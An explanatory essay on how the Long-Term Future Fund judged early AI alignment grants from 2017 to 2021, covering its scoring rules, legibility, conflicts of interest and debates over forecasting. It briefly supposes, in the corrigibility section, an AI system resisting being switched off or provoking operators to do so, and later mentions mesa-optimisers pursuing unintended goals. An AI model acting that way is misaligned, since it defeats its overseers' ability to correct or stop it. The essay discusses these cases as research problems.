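# What the Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports show about judging early alignment research

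## The fund, its reports and why early alignment research is hard to judge

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used donors' money to make grants for reducing global catastrophic risks, above all those from advanced artificial intelligence. It opened in 2017 within EA Funds, a platform of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) where donors give to a pool and people who know the field choose the recipients. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. By the time its managers closed it in 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds.

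That is a small sum for nine years of philanthropy, and much of it went out in small grants. Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, wrote in *Reflections on My Time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund was one of the first to make small grants to individuals. For several years the managers published their reasons for each grant, so outsiders can follow how a few people with little time judged research whose value might not be clear for a decade.

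### Who pays and who decides

The money came from private donors, large and small. In 2021 the managers expected to spend $3–8 million, up from $1.4 million in 2020. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records that they asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, for $1–1.5 million of this. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

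Fund managers evaluated applications and recommended grants. In 2020 there were five managers, all volunteers. According to Bergal, managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. This limited commitment was partly intentional. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a plan to rely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded and a minority of it making grants. CEA could reject recommended grants on legal grounds. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists two recommended grants that CEA did not approve, one because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals.

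By 2023, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score passed a threshold, called the funding bar. A marginal grant scores just above or just below that bar, so an extra donation would determine whether it is funded.

A payout report is the published list of a round's grants, with the date, the total, each recipient, the sum, a line about the project, and the managers' reasons. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) covers 13 grants worth $415,697. In that round, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its entry, and the length depended partly on how much time that manager had. So the reader mostly hears from a grant's strongest supporter, and a short entry doesn't necessarily mean the case for the grant was weak.

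### What the grants bought

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and keep doing so when the systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. Some of the work the LTFF paid for was theory, including what its practitioners call deconfusion research, which tries to make vague concepts in AI safety precise enough to reason about. One such concept is "corrigibility". A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off, but this behaviour is hard to specify. A system that scores points for finishing a task does better if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it also scores points for being switched off, it may have a reason to provoke its operators into doing so. A theorist has to say exactly what behaviour is wanted, and show that it is consistent, before an engineer can build or test a corrigible system.

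Other grants supported early experiments. Ought, a nonprofit that received $10,000 in November 2018, was studying whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into simpler ones that others could answer in isolation. The people stood in for AI systems that might one day do the same. Such an experiment yields results within months, but it is unclear how far those results apply to AI systems.

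Some grants also paid for time to learn, such as one in August 2019 that gave $23,000 for a year of building technical skills. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public, fund manager Adam Gleave said that many of its grants to individuals were for career transitions, such as retraining from one research field to another. Recipients often became independent researchers for a while, living on a grant and working outside any university, company or research organisation. They had no supervisor a funder could consult, and often no publications.

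### Two applicants

Suppose two fictional applicants, Ruth and Tomas, each ask for $30,000 to spend six months on the theory of when an AI system would accept being switched off. Their proposals are equally plausible, and neither applicant has published a paper.

Before deciding, the managers can read the proposals, talk to each applicant for an hour, and ask around. Ruth has posted small results on a public forum for a year, unpaid, and a researcher whom the managers trust has argued with her about them and was impressed. Tomas has had a full-time job and lives far from anyone the managers know. The managers fund both. They have more evidence about Ruth, but some of the difference reflects only where the two applicants have been living and working.

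Six months later, Ruth has posted a twenty-page paper and Tomas has posted nothing. An outsider can't tell why Tomas hasn't posted anything. He may have got stuck and given up, or sent his unpublished notes to a research group that found them useful. Or he may have spent five months showing that a promising approach can't work, in which case the managers made a reasonable bet that failed.

Nuño Sempere had this problem when he looked up the fund's early grantees for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He found little about many of them online and was at first inclined to count that as failure. When he followed up on some of them, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Some organizations also choose not to publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical work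 on alignment, for example, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal by default. The LTFF gave it $40,000 that month.

Ruth's paper is good evidence that she can finish a project and write it up. It doesn't show whether the theory would help with an AI system that nobody has built, and a real test may be years away. She might also have written the same paper in her evenings without the $30,000.

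### Ability, direction and difference made

Calling a grant "good" combines three judgments that need different evidence: whether the person is able, whether the research direction is good, and whether the grant changes what happens. An able person can spend a year on a hopeless idea, and a grant to a good project may change little if other funders would have paid for it.

Ability is the easiest of these to learn about, but the usual signals are less reliable than they look. In the 2020 question session, a commenter pointed out that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about whether the applicant could have done well. Gleave largely agreed. He had often seen extremely talented people fail to get PhD places that he was sure they would have been offered a few years earlier. He saw a grant partly as a way to provide the missing evidence, because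 a period of funded work gives the person a portfolio that a cautious employer can inspect. On that view, a grant to a newcomer can be worthwhile even if the research itself achieves little, which makes it even harder to judge from the research whether the grant succeeded.

To judge a project's direction, a manager can use an inside view, which is their own model of why the project would or would not help, or practice deference, which is relying on the judgment of trusted people. An inside view can be wrong, and in theoretical work there may be no evidence to correct it for years. Deference draws on people who know more, but if three managers all defer to the same researcher, their three votes reflect only one opinion. Deference also tends to reduce legibility, the degree to which an outsider can check the reasons for a grant from public information. For example, anyone can read Ruth's forum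 posts, but only the managers heard what the researcher thought of her.

The difference a grant makes depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. A manager can ask whether the applicant has other offers or would do the work anyway. Gleave wanted a compelling case that no existing organisation would suit an applicant before he would fund independent work. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside established institutions, especially academia, and were more willing to pay people to stay out of them. Managers could therefore agree about an applicant's talent and still disagree about the grant.

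The fund's strategy also makes its results hard to judge. Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants may fail, because a few large successes can make up for the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each grant has a 10% chance of a large success at a good fund and a 5% chance at a mediocre one. In a round of 13 grants, the size of the August 2019 round, the good fund has no large success with probability 0.9¹³, or about 25%, and the mediocre fund with probability 0.95¹³, or about 51%. A round with no large success is therefore only about twice as likely under the mediocre fund, which is weak evidence for telling the two apart. The calculation also assumes that everyone can recognise a success when it comes.

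### One manager, then a committee

The fund's first manager, Nick Beckstead, mostly avoided these problems by supporting groups he already knew. He was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, and ran the LTFF on the side.

His first grant was an exception. In March 2017 he gave $14,838, all the money the fund then had, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new organisation offering administrative and technical help to researchers. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) gives his reasons in a few bullet points, which touch on all three judgments. The basic idea made sense to him. He knew the founder, Andrew Critch, and believed Critch could carry it out. He thought he was a natural first person to ask for funding, and he "did not check much" whether anyone else would have paid. He also expected to be able to tell after a year or two roughly how helpful the organisation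 had been, which funders of theoretical research usually can't count on.

More than a year passed before the next round, while donations piled up. In an April 2018 update, Beckstead said that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because he lacked the time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about a badly vetted project, which could represent important ideas poorly, or fail and then linger, keeping a better one from taking its place. That July, Gaensbauer (2018) objected in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* that the fund's web page promised donors a continuing record of support for newer organisations. Beckstead replied that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had more money, and that a manager with more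 time would probably be preferable if CEA could find someone suitable.

By then he had already recommended grants that would empty the fund. As EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists them, four established organisations shared $917,002 of LTFF money:

| Recipient | Amount | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | mathematical alignment research |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $174,021 | workshops on reasoning |
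| CEA | $162,537 | a new project to expand academic research on global priorities |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | career advice |

Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers, with some extra for MIRI, and suggested that the recipients use the money to save their employees' time, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of the organisations. Donors could learn from this how he had divided the money, but very little about why he thought MIRI's research was good.

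In October 2018 CEA handed the fund to a committee. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who had helped several effective altruist organisations grow, chaired it. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu, and Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer were advisers. CEA's *Announcing New EA Funds Management Teams* explained that the change would provide more hours for finding and vetting grants, wider personal networks and more capacity for detailed write-ups, and would let more people learn grantmaking. It said the largest risk was plausibly that the members would fail to agree. The new team was considering approval voting, in which each member marks every grant they would accept.

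The committee made its first grants within weeks. According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the committee received more than 50 applications from smaller projects and awarded about $95,500. A summer school on AI safety got $21,000, partly because some members had private knowledge of earlier participants' experiences. An online forecasting community got $20,000, and a one-day meeting of AI researchers got about $4,500. The remaining $50,000, slightly more than half of the total, went to MIRI and Ought.

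Larks, who reviews AI safety organisations each year to help donors choose, doubted at the end of 2018 that extra managers would solve the underlying problem. Larks reasoned that the old management had presumably come across plenty of possible grants in its ordinary work, and would have made them if the fund really had a lower barrier to giving than Open Philanthropy. Larks conceded that a bigger team might find more uncontroversial ideas.

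The November round is some evidence against this. Even in a hurried process, the committee saw about $250,000 worth of small projects that it would have been interested in funding, and it left part of its money unspent because it had no time to evaluate them properly. Beckstead had also said he lacked time. But Larks was asking about willingness as well as time, and the round could not settle the question of willingness, because the committee gave half the money to two known organisations. In April 2019 the same committee gave most of a much larger sum to individuals and small projects, and explained its decisions at length.

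## 2019: long written reasons and the dispute they caused

In the April 2019 round, the committee recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The fund made 21 of them, worth $875,150, and private donors paid for the other two. The round was this large partly because of an unexpected donation of about $715,000. It arrived after the managers had taken applications for about a month, so they reopened applications for two more weeks. CFAR, MIRI and Ought together received $250,000, which left $625,150 for 18 individuals and small projects.

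Larks had doubted that more managers would lead to different grants, but the round shows that the committee was willing to fund the small, unfamiliar projects that Beckstead had declined to review. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement of the round tried to test Larks's doubt. They counted 20 of the 23 recommendations, all but the three organisations, as grants that neither individual donors nor a larger foundation would have found. That count is too high, because private donors paid for two of the 20 and another recipient already had money from two other grantmakers.

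Habryka, who worked on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, wrote most of the entries. In the April report on the EA Funds site, he complained that funders in effective altruism give applicants little feedback, and he tried to explain "the real reasons" for each grant, including his biggest hesitations. He thought some grants had arguments that would be easier to defend in public, but he gave the ones that had driven his decisions and apologised that some would be hard to follow. His colleagues wrote far less. Matt Wage covered a $26,250 grant for a biosecurity summit in two sentences, neither of which gives a reason for the grant.

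### How the committee chose

Habryka described the procedure in the comments. Each member and adviser first scored the applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, mostly independently, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The committee then held video meetings about every application that at least one person liked. Between meetings, members talked to applicants and references, and argued one to one about deeper disagreements, such as how much money should go to individuals. Many scores changed, and by the end almost every grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

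Some members were unhappy with this. Habryka thought it favoured applications that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting, which suits a fund poorly if it hopes for a few large successes. Partway through the review, the committee tried another method. Each member proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, and separately how to spend 45% of it. Grants on a member's 15% list went ahead mostly at that member's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The committee then combined the 45% lists and made grants from them until the money ran out. On a budget of about $923,000, 15% is about $138,000, enough for one member to fund four grants of $30,000.

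The committee adopted the second method, which changed only two decisions, adding one grant and removing another. This is weak evidence that the voting rule didn't matter much, because the members had just spent weeks discussing the applications and changing each other's minds.

### Backing a researcher while doubting the research

Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science, received $30,000 so he could spend less time teaching and more on alignment. He worked on impact measures, which are attempts to define mathematically how much an AI system changes its surroundings. The aim is to limit those changes, so that a system told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop. His proposal, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises a system for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals.

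Habryka liked the way Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, and asked early on for advice about what to study. He had started on open problems long before finishing the usual recommended reading, and quickly produced new results, some with DeepMind's safety team. Anyone can check most of this, because Turner did it in public.

Habryka was much less positive about the research direction. He himself thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he saw as the core problems, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He worried that a grant could draw attention away from better approaches, and asked readers not to take it as an endorsement of the direction. But he did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view in this case, so he mostly deferred to other researchers whose judgment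 he trusted and who were excited about the work. Without them, he wrote, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large.

Habryka is unusually candid here, and he separates Turner's ability from the merits of his research direction. But deference alone could not settle whether the direction was good, because Habryka had heard from researchers on both sides and had to decide which of them to defer to. He did not name the researchers who were enthusiastic about impact measures or give their arguments, so readers can check the case for Turner's ability but not the case for impact measures.

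### Three grants for deconfusion research

Alex Zhu recommended three grants of $30,000 each for independent deconfusion research. One was for studying how organisms and ecosystems survive constant mutation, in the hope of clarifying what it would mean for an AI system to explore safely or cope with unfamiliar conditions. Another was for proving claims about what a given AI system can and cannot represent. AlphaGo, for example, can represent only Go positions, so it cannot represent a plan for taking over the world, and the researcher wanted to make such intuitions rigorous. The third was for finding the basic elements of hierarchical abstractions, using several branches of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience.

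Zhu described the three projects and, for two of them, the researchers' earlier careers. Zhu gave nearly identical reasons for funding each project, in about a sentence, saying that the research direction was promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety in every conversation with the researcher. One of the three also had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher. In each case, Zhu added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work.

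Learning a lot from someone is evidence of their ability, and may be the best available when there are no publications, but it depends heavily on the listener. A researcher who shares Zhu's assumptions and interests will be easier for Zhu to learn from, whether or not the assumptions are right. MIRI's assessment could have corrected for this, but only after the fund had spent the money, and Zhu did not say when MIRI would make the assessment or what result would count as a failure. MIRI was also keeping most of its research private by then, so outsiders had little reason to expect to see the assessment. MIRI, a small institute, had a part in both recommending and judging this research, and it received a grant in the same round.

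### How much to give to the best guess

Habryka's first reason for giving $50,000 to MIRI was its research. He saw MIRI as trying to produce a fundamental theory of intelligent agents, comparable to the work of Turing or Shannon. His evidence of progress was an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He wasn't sure the result was useful, but it surprised him and made him less pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could work at all.

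Much of the remaining evidence was about people. MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status, which Habryka took as a strong sign of integrity. He concluded that MIRI's strange decisions would often be right even when he couldn't understand the reasons for them. He also counted MIRI's supporters in its favour, including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

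Integrity is a good reason to expect a group to spend money on what it believes in, but it is much weaker evidence that the group's theory will succeed. A funder who trusts a group even when its choices look wrong has few ways to discover a mistake. The group's supporters are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since some may have relied on each other. Habryka himself raised this problem in August, when discussing research on biological risks. He worried about information cascades, in which people share their conclusions without their reasons until everyone believes something because everyone else does.

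Given such a favourable view, $50,000 looks small. Habryka explained that MIRI already had solid funding, so extra money would probably achieve less there, but he was unsure of this reasoning. He expected a few projects to be worth far more than the rest, and a project's value to depend mainly on things that change slowly, such as its core staff and choice of problem. If so, a funder should keep giving to the project it thinks is best long after the obvious funding gaps are filled.

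He then argued against concentrating the money. Doing so helps only if the funder can tell which projects are in the tail, and he found it hard to judge how uncertain he was about that. A funder also learns about more groups by spreading its money. And too much money can harm a recipient, which may hire too fast, lose focus or attract people who mainly want the money.

Suppose that one of ten groups produces 100 units of value per dollar and the other nine produce 1 each. An even split yields 10.9 units per dollar. A funder that gives everything to one group, with a 30% chance of picking the best, can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7. Poor judgment therefore shrinks the gain from concentrating but doesn't remove it, unless the funder does no better than chance. Diminishing returns, which the calculation leaves out, can also remove the gain, and Habryka thought they applied to MIRI. He ended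 the entry by saying he was confused about the value of giving MIRI more.

### The cost of assessing a stranger

The committee had received almost 100 applications, and a commenter asked why it had turned most of them down. The first reason Habryka listed was that some plans seemed good, but he had no time to find out whether the applicants could carry them out. He said this was probably why the grants leaned towards people the team already knew. His other reasons included plans he couldn't understand and requests below the fund's $10,000 minimum.

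He estimated that assessing an applicant takes at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, if the manager has only the application and the plan needs real skill. Those hours go to interviews, testimonials and analysis. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He estimated 250 to 500 extra hours for about 100 applications, which implies that the managers would have had to investigate about 50 applicants, half of the pool, from scratch (250 ÷ 5 and 500 ÷ 10 both equal 50).

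Habryka thought that early filtering might halve the work, to between 125 and 250 hours. The round already took the committee about 80 hours, so the total would be 205 to 330 hours in a month. The upper end is equivalent to two full-time jobs, and the managers were volunteers with other work.

Much here depends on the claim that unvetted grants do harm on average, which Habryka offered as a guess, without data. It resembles Beckstead's earlier worry about badly vetted projects. If it is right, a fund that is short of time should turn strangers away, even though some of them would have done excellent work. If the average unvetted grant is only slightly worse than a vetted one, the fund was losing good projects for little benefit. Habryka didn't apply the rule strictly himself, and recommended a $10,000 grant for self-study although he did not know the recipient well and had not looked in any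 detail into the reviews he had received. He justified the lighter check by the small sum and the low risk of harm.

### Networks, conflicts of interest and proposed remedies

Several commenters were troubled that the fund relied on personal acquaintance. One wanted a fund where getting a grant did not depend heavily on living near a grantmaker or knowing one. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written about. He said that referrals from people he trusted and good judgment shown in public, for instance on forums, mattered more than direct contact. He also denied that most of the managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. He was the only one who did, and CEA had deliberately picked people whose networks did not overlap.

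The reply addresses part of the complaint, since applicants didn't need to know a manager and public writing gave people without contacts a way in. But by the same count Habryka had dealt with about 8 of the 14, and he conceded that it was often very hard to judge the competence of someone with no referral and no public record. Someone like Tomas, the fictional applicant with a full-time job and no contacts, would still have been at a disadvantage.

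Knowing applicants well also creates conflicts of interest. Habryka was the main advocate for a $20,000 grant to someone who lived in his group house. He disclosed this and said he had seen no externally verifiable evidence that clearly showed the person's judgment and competence. He relied on his own impression, the views of other people he had consulted, and a strong recommendation from a researcher who wanted to hire the grantee. One commenter restated the criticism as a general rule that grantmakers should not take part in decisions about their friends.

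Such a rule has a drawback, since the manager with the conflict is often the one who knows most. Disclosure lets the committee use that knowledge and alerts readers to the conflict, but it adds no independent evidence. In August the committee went a little further with one grant. The recipient had been living with Zhu and helping with odd jobs, so Zhu's entry included a separate assessment by Habryka. Zhu also disclosed a friendship in two other entries, so three of Zhu's four August grants involved a disclosed personal relationship.

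Another proposal was blind review, in which managers would judge a plan without knowing who wrote it. This would protect applicants the managers didn't know and remove most conflicts of interest. It would also have removed the main reason for the Turner grant, because a blind reader would have seen the research direction that Habryka doubted but not the record that impressed him. Managers would still have to check applicants' skill afterwards. If all 100 applicants were strangers and none were filtered out first, checking them at 5 to 10 hours each would take 500 to 1,000 hours.

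The remaining option was to add staff. A commenter argued that two people working full time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for giving away nearly $1 million. Habryka replied that other funders in the field moved even more money per employee. By his figures, Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants worth at least $100 million a year, or about $5–7 million each. But two people spending a month on $923,150 is about $5.5 million per person per year, so the commenter's proposal roughly matched Open Philanthropy's ratio. Small grants to individuals probably need more hours per dollar than large grants to established groups, so the request looks modest.

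Habryka's better argument was that very few people had a record of good judgment in this area and nearly all of them had other full-time jobs, so requiring more hours would mean choosing worse judges. He was open to hiring a part-time assistant for interviews and background research, though he didn't know who would manage one. Another commenter suggested spending about 5% of the fund's money on a permanent secretariat, or about $46,000 for this round.

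Habryka had offered public feedback to any rejected applicant who asked for it in the thread. Without that offer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group whose application was rejected, could not have replied to his assessment. He had thought the institute's main audience was policymakers, and he was not very excited about outreach to them at that stage. The institute answered that it also wrote for experts on catastrophic risk, and that someone who knew more about policy should arguably have reviewed that part of the proposal. It also proposed using outside peer reviewers, as scientific funders do.

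### Whether harsh comments discourage openness

Critics objected most to a recommended $28,000 grant to give medallists at mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about scientific reasoning. One critic argued that the grant fell far short of the standard of evidence that effective altruism demands. Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund whatever they think most effective, without limiting themselves to evidence that is easy to communicate. He added that they should then explain as much of their reasoning as they can and look for counterarguments.

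Some commenters were mocking. Others defended the report and worried about the effect of the mockery. One called it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detail. The same commenter warned that having to defend 14 detailed entries against sometimes rude attacks gave Habryka a strong reason not to write such reports again. Another predicted that people would become less willing to serve as grantmakers, publish their reasons and answer questions about them. Grantees might also stop agreeing to public discussion of their work.

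On the other side, a prospective applicant argued that grantmakers cannot improve without criticism and should welcome even criticism made in bad faith. Somebody replied that good feedback was scarcer than feedback in general in a thread of more than 100 comments. Habryka wanted people to feel free to post gut reactions, because a valid objection can be hard to turn into a precise proposal. He later said he was quite happy with how the discussion had gone.

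Habryka's next entries were just as long, so the comments evidently did not silence him. This is poor evidence about how they affected anyone else, because one commenter thought he was more willing than most people to put up with such treatment. The managers who had written short entries in April did not start writing long ones in August.

### What changed in August

The August report on the EA Funds site gives more varied reasons for technical and theoretical grants. Zhu again relied on conversation and on MIRI. A $30,000 grant went to a researcher applying abstract mathematics to self-reference, the problem of a system reasoning about itself. The researcher had impressed Zhu in discussion and had an internship offer from MIRI. A $20,000 grant for the theory of complex systems had a MIRI researcher's recommendation. This time the recipient planned to publish a paper, which outsiders could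 eventually read.

The $10,000 grant to Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate who wanted to learn machine learning, was based on a paper he had co-written about mesa-optimisers. These are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one they were trained on. Habryka wrote that he had kept using the paper's terms and that it had clarified for him how a system like AlphaGo Zero works. He ranked it as probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the past year. He did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed, so the paper was stronger evidence for the value of this type of research than for Skalse's ability. Still, readers who disagreed with Habryka could read the paper and explain why, which they could not do with Zhu's conversations.

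Habryka also explained why he gave little weight to the usual academic signals. He thought technical academia rewards writing that looks impressive and is hard to understand, while the most useful ideas in alignment have simple cores, so heavy mathematics might be a sign that someone was optimising for the wrong thing. He also gave little weight to about 60 testimonials supplied by a productivity coach who received $23,000, because none contained a negative word and no unbiased sample would look like that. Both points have some merit, but a manager who discounts publications and testimonials has to rely more on personal judgment and friends' opinions, the sources that commenters had objected to in April.

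Long entries could also mislead readers about the reasons for a grant. Habryka wrote the entries for three August grants because he had the time, although colleagues were keener on the grants and he might not have made them alone. One entry contains a long analysis of how journals review clinical trials. He said he had developed the models in it while writing and that they had played no part in the decision, though they could help readers predict his future recommendations.

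In April a commenter asked how the fund would follow up on its grants. Habryka said that nobody had time to do it properly, and that for now he would examine past results when grantees applied again. An early test of this approach was AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring researchers together for short projects. It received $25,000 in April, when Habryka wrote that he would want to talk to the organisers a fair bit more before renewing the grant. They applied again in the next round, sooner than he expected, and he did not find time to do so. He recommended $41,000 anyway and called it the grant he was most uncertain about. After signing off on the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event.

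## 2020 to mid-2023: committee scores, a first look back and fewer reports

When AI Safety Camp's organisers applied again in early 2021, Habryka did the missing follow-up, surveying some past participants and talking to alumni who had since done promising work. In the May 2021 report on the EA Funds site, he wrote that the camp still seemed short of mentoring. But some alumni had benefited a great deal and none reported substantial harm, so he recommended $85,000.

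Zhu left the committee early in 2020, and the fund looked for replacements who knew AI safety well enough to assess technical applications. It chose Adam Gleave, a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. That December, Gleave, Bergal, Habryka, Matt Wage and Helen Toner answered questions from the public for four days.

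### What an average score rewards

By then the average of the managers' scores determined whether an application passed the funding bar. Managers used the usual scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact.

One enthusiastic manager can get an application funded even if the others like it only mildly. Suppose that five managers score an application 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2.2, which is above a threshold of 2.0. If the first manager had given it a 2 instead of a 5, the average would have been 1.6 and the application would have failed.

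The actual threshold was higher. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question session, one manager put it at 2.5 and treated 2.0 as the score of a good application. The threshold later rose to 2.9. Five scores must total at least 12.5 to average 2.5, so the enthusiast in the example would need two more points from colleagues. Scores of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1, for instance, would average 2.6. But a strong opponent has as much influence as a strong supporter. If the manager who gave the 1 gave −2 instead, the average would drop to 2.0.

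Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds and advised the managers, thought the rule was close to the best available because an excited minority could win, but he wondered whether the threshold should be a little lower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund went further. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes a system designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender likes. Gleave wanted to know which approach worked better, and suggested checking how past grants had turned out when the managers' scores had differed widely.

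### Independent researchers or organisations

A commenter in the session noticed that all but one of the November 2020 grants had gone to individuals. Habryka said the LTFF filled a large gap. Open Philanthropy rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many donors avoided giving to individuals because such gifts were not tax-deductible. He also thought that independent work suited the field, because it needed many people exploring different directions, much as academics do with their own grants, and because online forums let them contribute without an organisation.

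Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and he valued the structure and mentoring that organisations provide. He saw grants to individuals mainly as temporary support until there were enough jobs. He estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. He expected that growth to overtake the supply of new talent within three to seven years, after which the fund would give a smaller share of its grants to individuals.

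Linda Linsefors, a commenter, replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had not had AI safety mentors either. This shows that people can succeed without mentors, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because it leaves out those who tried and failed. Comparing output would also be a poor test, because if organisations hire the strongest candidates, independent researchers will look less productive even if working alone does them no harm. Gleave hoped for case studies of past breakthroughs and of how funding shapes academic research, but doubted that they would give a definitive answer.

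The disagreement affected how managers wrote about particular grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, Habryka explained his doubts about CHAI, which was to receive $75,000 for a research engineer. Several authors had told him that they had to cut some of their papers' most important contributions to alignment in order to pass peer review. Some had also added simulations with trivially predictable results. He supported the grant anyway, and noted that most of his colleagues did not share his scepticism. Gleave, who worked at CHAI, took no part in the decision for that reason.

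Gleave recommended $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research by Adam Shimi, who wanted to define precisely what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Shimi had a PhD and was looking for a job at an organisation. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at MIRI, was mentoring him for about an hour a week. These circumstances partly made up for what Gleave thought independent researchers lacked. The two managers could therefore support many of the same grants, and differed mostly over how much reassurance they needed.

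### Were the grants too easy to defend?

Linch Zhang, then an outside commenter and later a fund manager, read the fund's three 2020 reports and found only one grant that he was fairly confident was a mistake. This worried him because EA Funds was supposed to find opportunities that ordinary donors could not assess. If a moderately informed donor agreed with nearly everything, he thought, the managers might be avoiding their best ideas because those ideas were hard to explain. He remembered being suspicious of several April 2019 grants that he now thought were good.

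Zhang admitted that there were other explanations. He and the managers might have similar tastes, and the community had become more used to paying independent researchers. But Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards safer grants. He thought it had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot", and said it was one reason he had become less involved. He also thought losing Zhu had hurt the fund greatly here. Zhu had recommended the deconfusion grants of 2019, which were among the hardest for outsiders to check.

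Gleave defended legibility in the session with the Long-Term Future Fund, arguing that organisations generally work better when someone can hold them to account, which outsiders can't do without understanding the decisions. Donors who understand less will also reasonably give less, so a fund that makes slightly better but more obscure grants may do less good in total. He said he voted on the fund's money much as he would on his own, except that he was more careful about conflicts of interest. If a grant needed a lot of context, the managers could sometimes pass it to a private donor who had time to hear the whole case.

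Habryka's testimony is the best evidence for Zhang's suspicion, since he had watched the committee from the inside. It doesn't establish that the fund lost much, because nobody named a good project that it had turned down for being hard to explain. The pressure is easier to document. One manager said they heard roughly twice as many complaints that the fund took too much risk as that it took too little, and in a 2020 survey some donors asked for more grants to established institutions. Vollmer was considering two funds, one relying on the managers' judgment and the other making grants that were easier to explain.

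Vollmer also thought that some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good", that some of the public criticism had been correct, and that the fund had since made improvements that would prevent similar mistakes. He would not say which grants he meant, because naming them could hurt the recipients. As a result, readers can't compare his verdicts with the long rationales to find out where the reasoning went wrong.

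### Why there were no forecasts

Written predictions would have made such comparisons easier. A manager might have written that there was a 40% chance that a grantee would, within two years, publish a paper that a named expert found useful. When someone asked whether the managers made such predictions, Habryka said that they had not done so formally, though they had sometimes noted what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea.

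He blamed the time forecasting would take. Five people who readily disagree would have to settle on a definition of success, and in his work at LessWrong a useful set of forecasts had usually taken him at least 5 to 10 hours. At that rate, one set for each of the 34 grants from 2020 would have taken at least 170 to 340 hours. The committee spent about 80 hours on the whole April 2019 round.

Michael Aird, a commenter, pointed out that the managers did not have to agree and could each forecast whichever outcomes seemed sensible to them. The fund could later ignore any question that turned out to be badly worded. Vollmer suggested a quicker version, in which managers would predict whether a trusted outsider who knew the project would rate it at least 7 out of 10 after a year. This would save most of the time and show whether managers were overconfident. For theoretical research, however, the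 outsider might still be relying on an impression of the researcher after a year, with no more evidence about the theory than the managers had at the start.

Gleave thought the existing scores already served much of the purpose of a forecast. They record how much each manager liked a grant, which allows the comparison he proposed. But a score of 4 doesn't record what the manager expected to happen, so it is hard to show from later events that the score was wrong.

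### The evidence behind two grants in 2021

Bergal became chair in February 2021. In the first report after that, Hubinger, who had joined as a guest manager, recommended $35,000 for John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Wentworth wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that most trained AI systems would arrive at concepts similar to the ones people use, because those concepts are such natural ways to describe the world. If the hypothesis is true, it might be easier to understand what goes on inside an AI system and to get it to pursue something people care about.

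Hubinger gave three reasons for supporting the grant. He thought understanding abstractions was likely to be very useful for AI safety. He also thought many of Wentworth's published posts were good, and said he would have supported the grant on that basis even if he hadn't liked the new project, because he believed proven researchers should have a kind of tenure. Finally, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI were very positive about the work.

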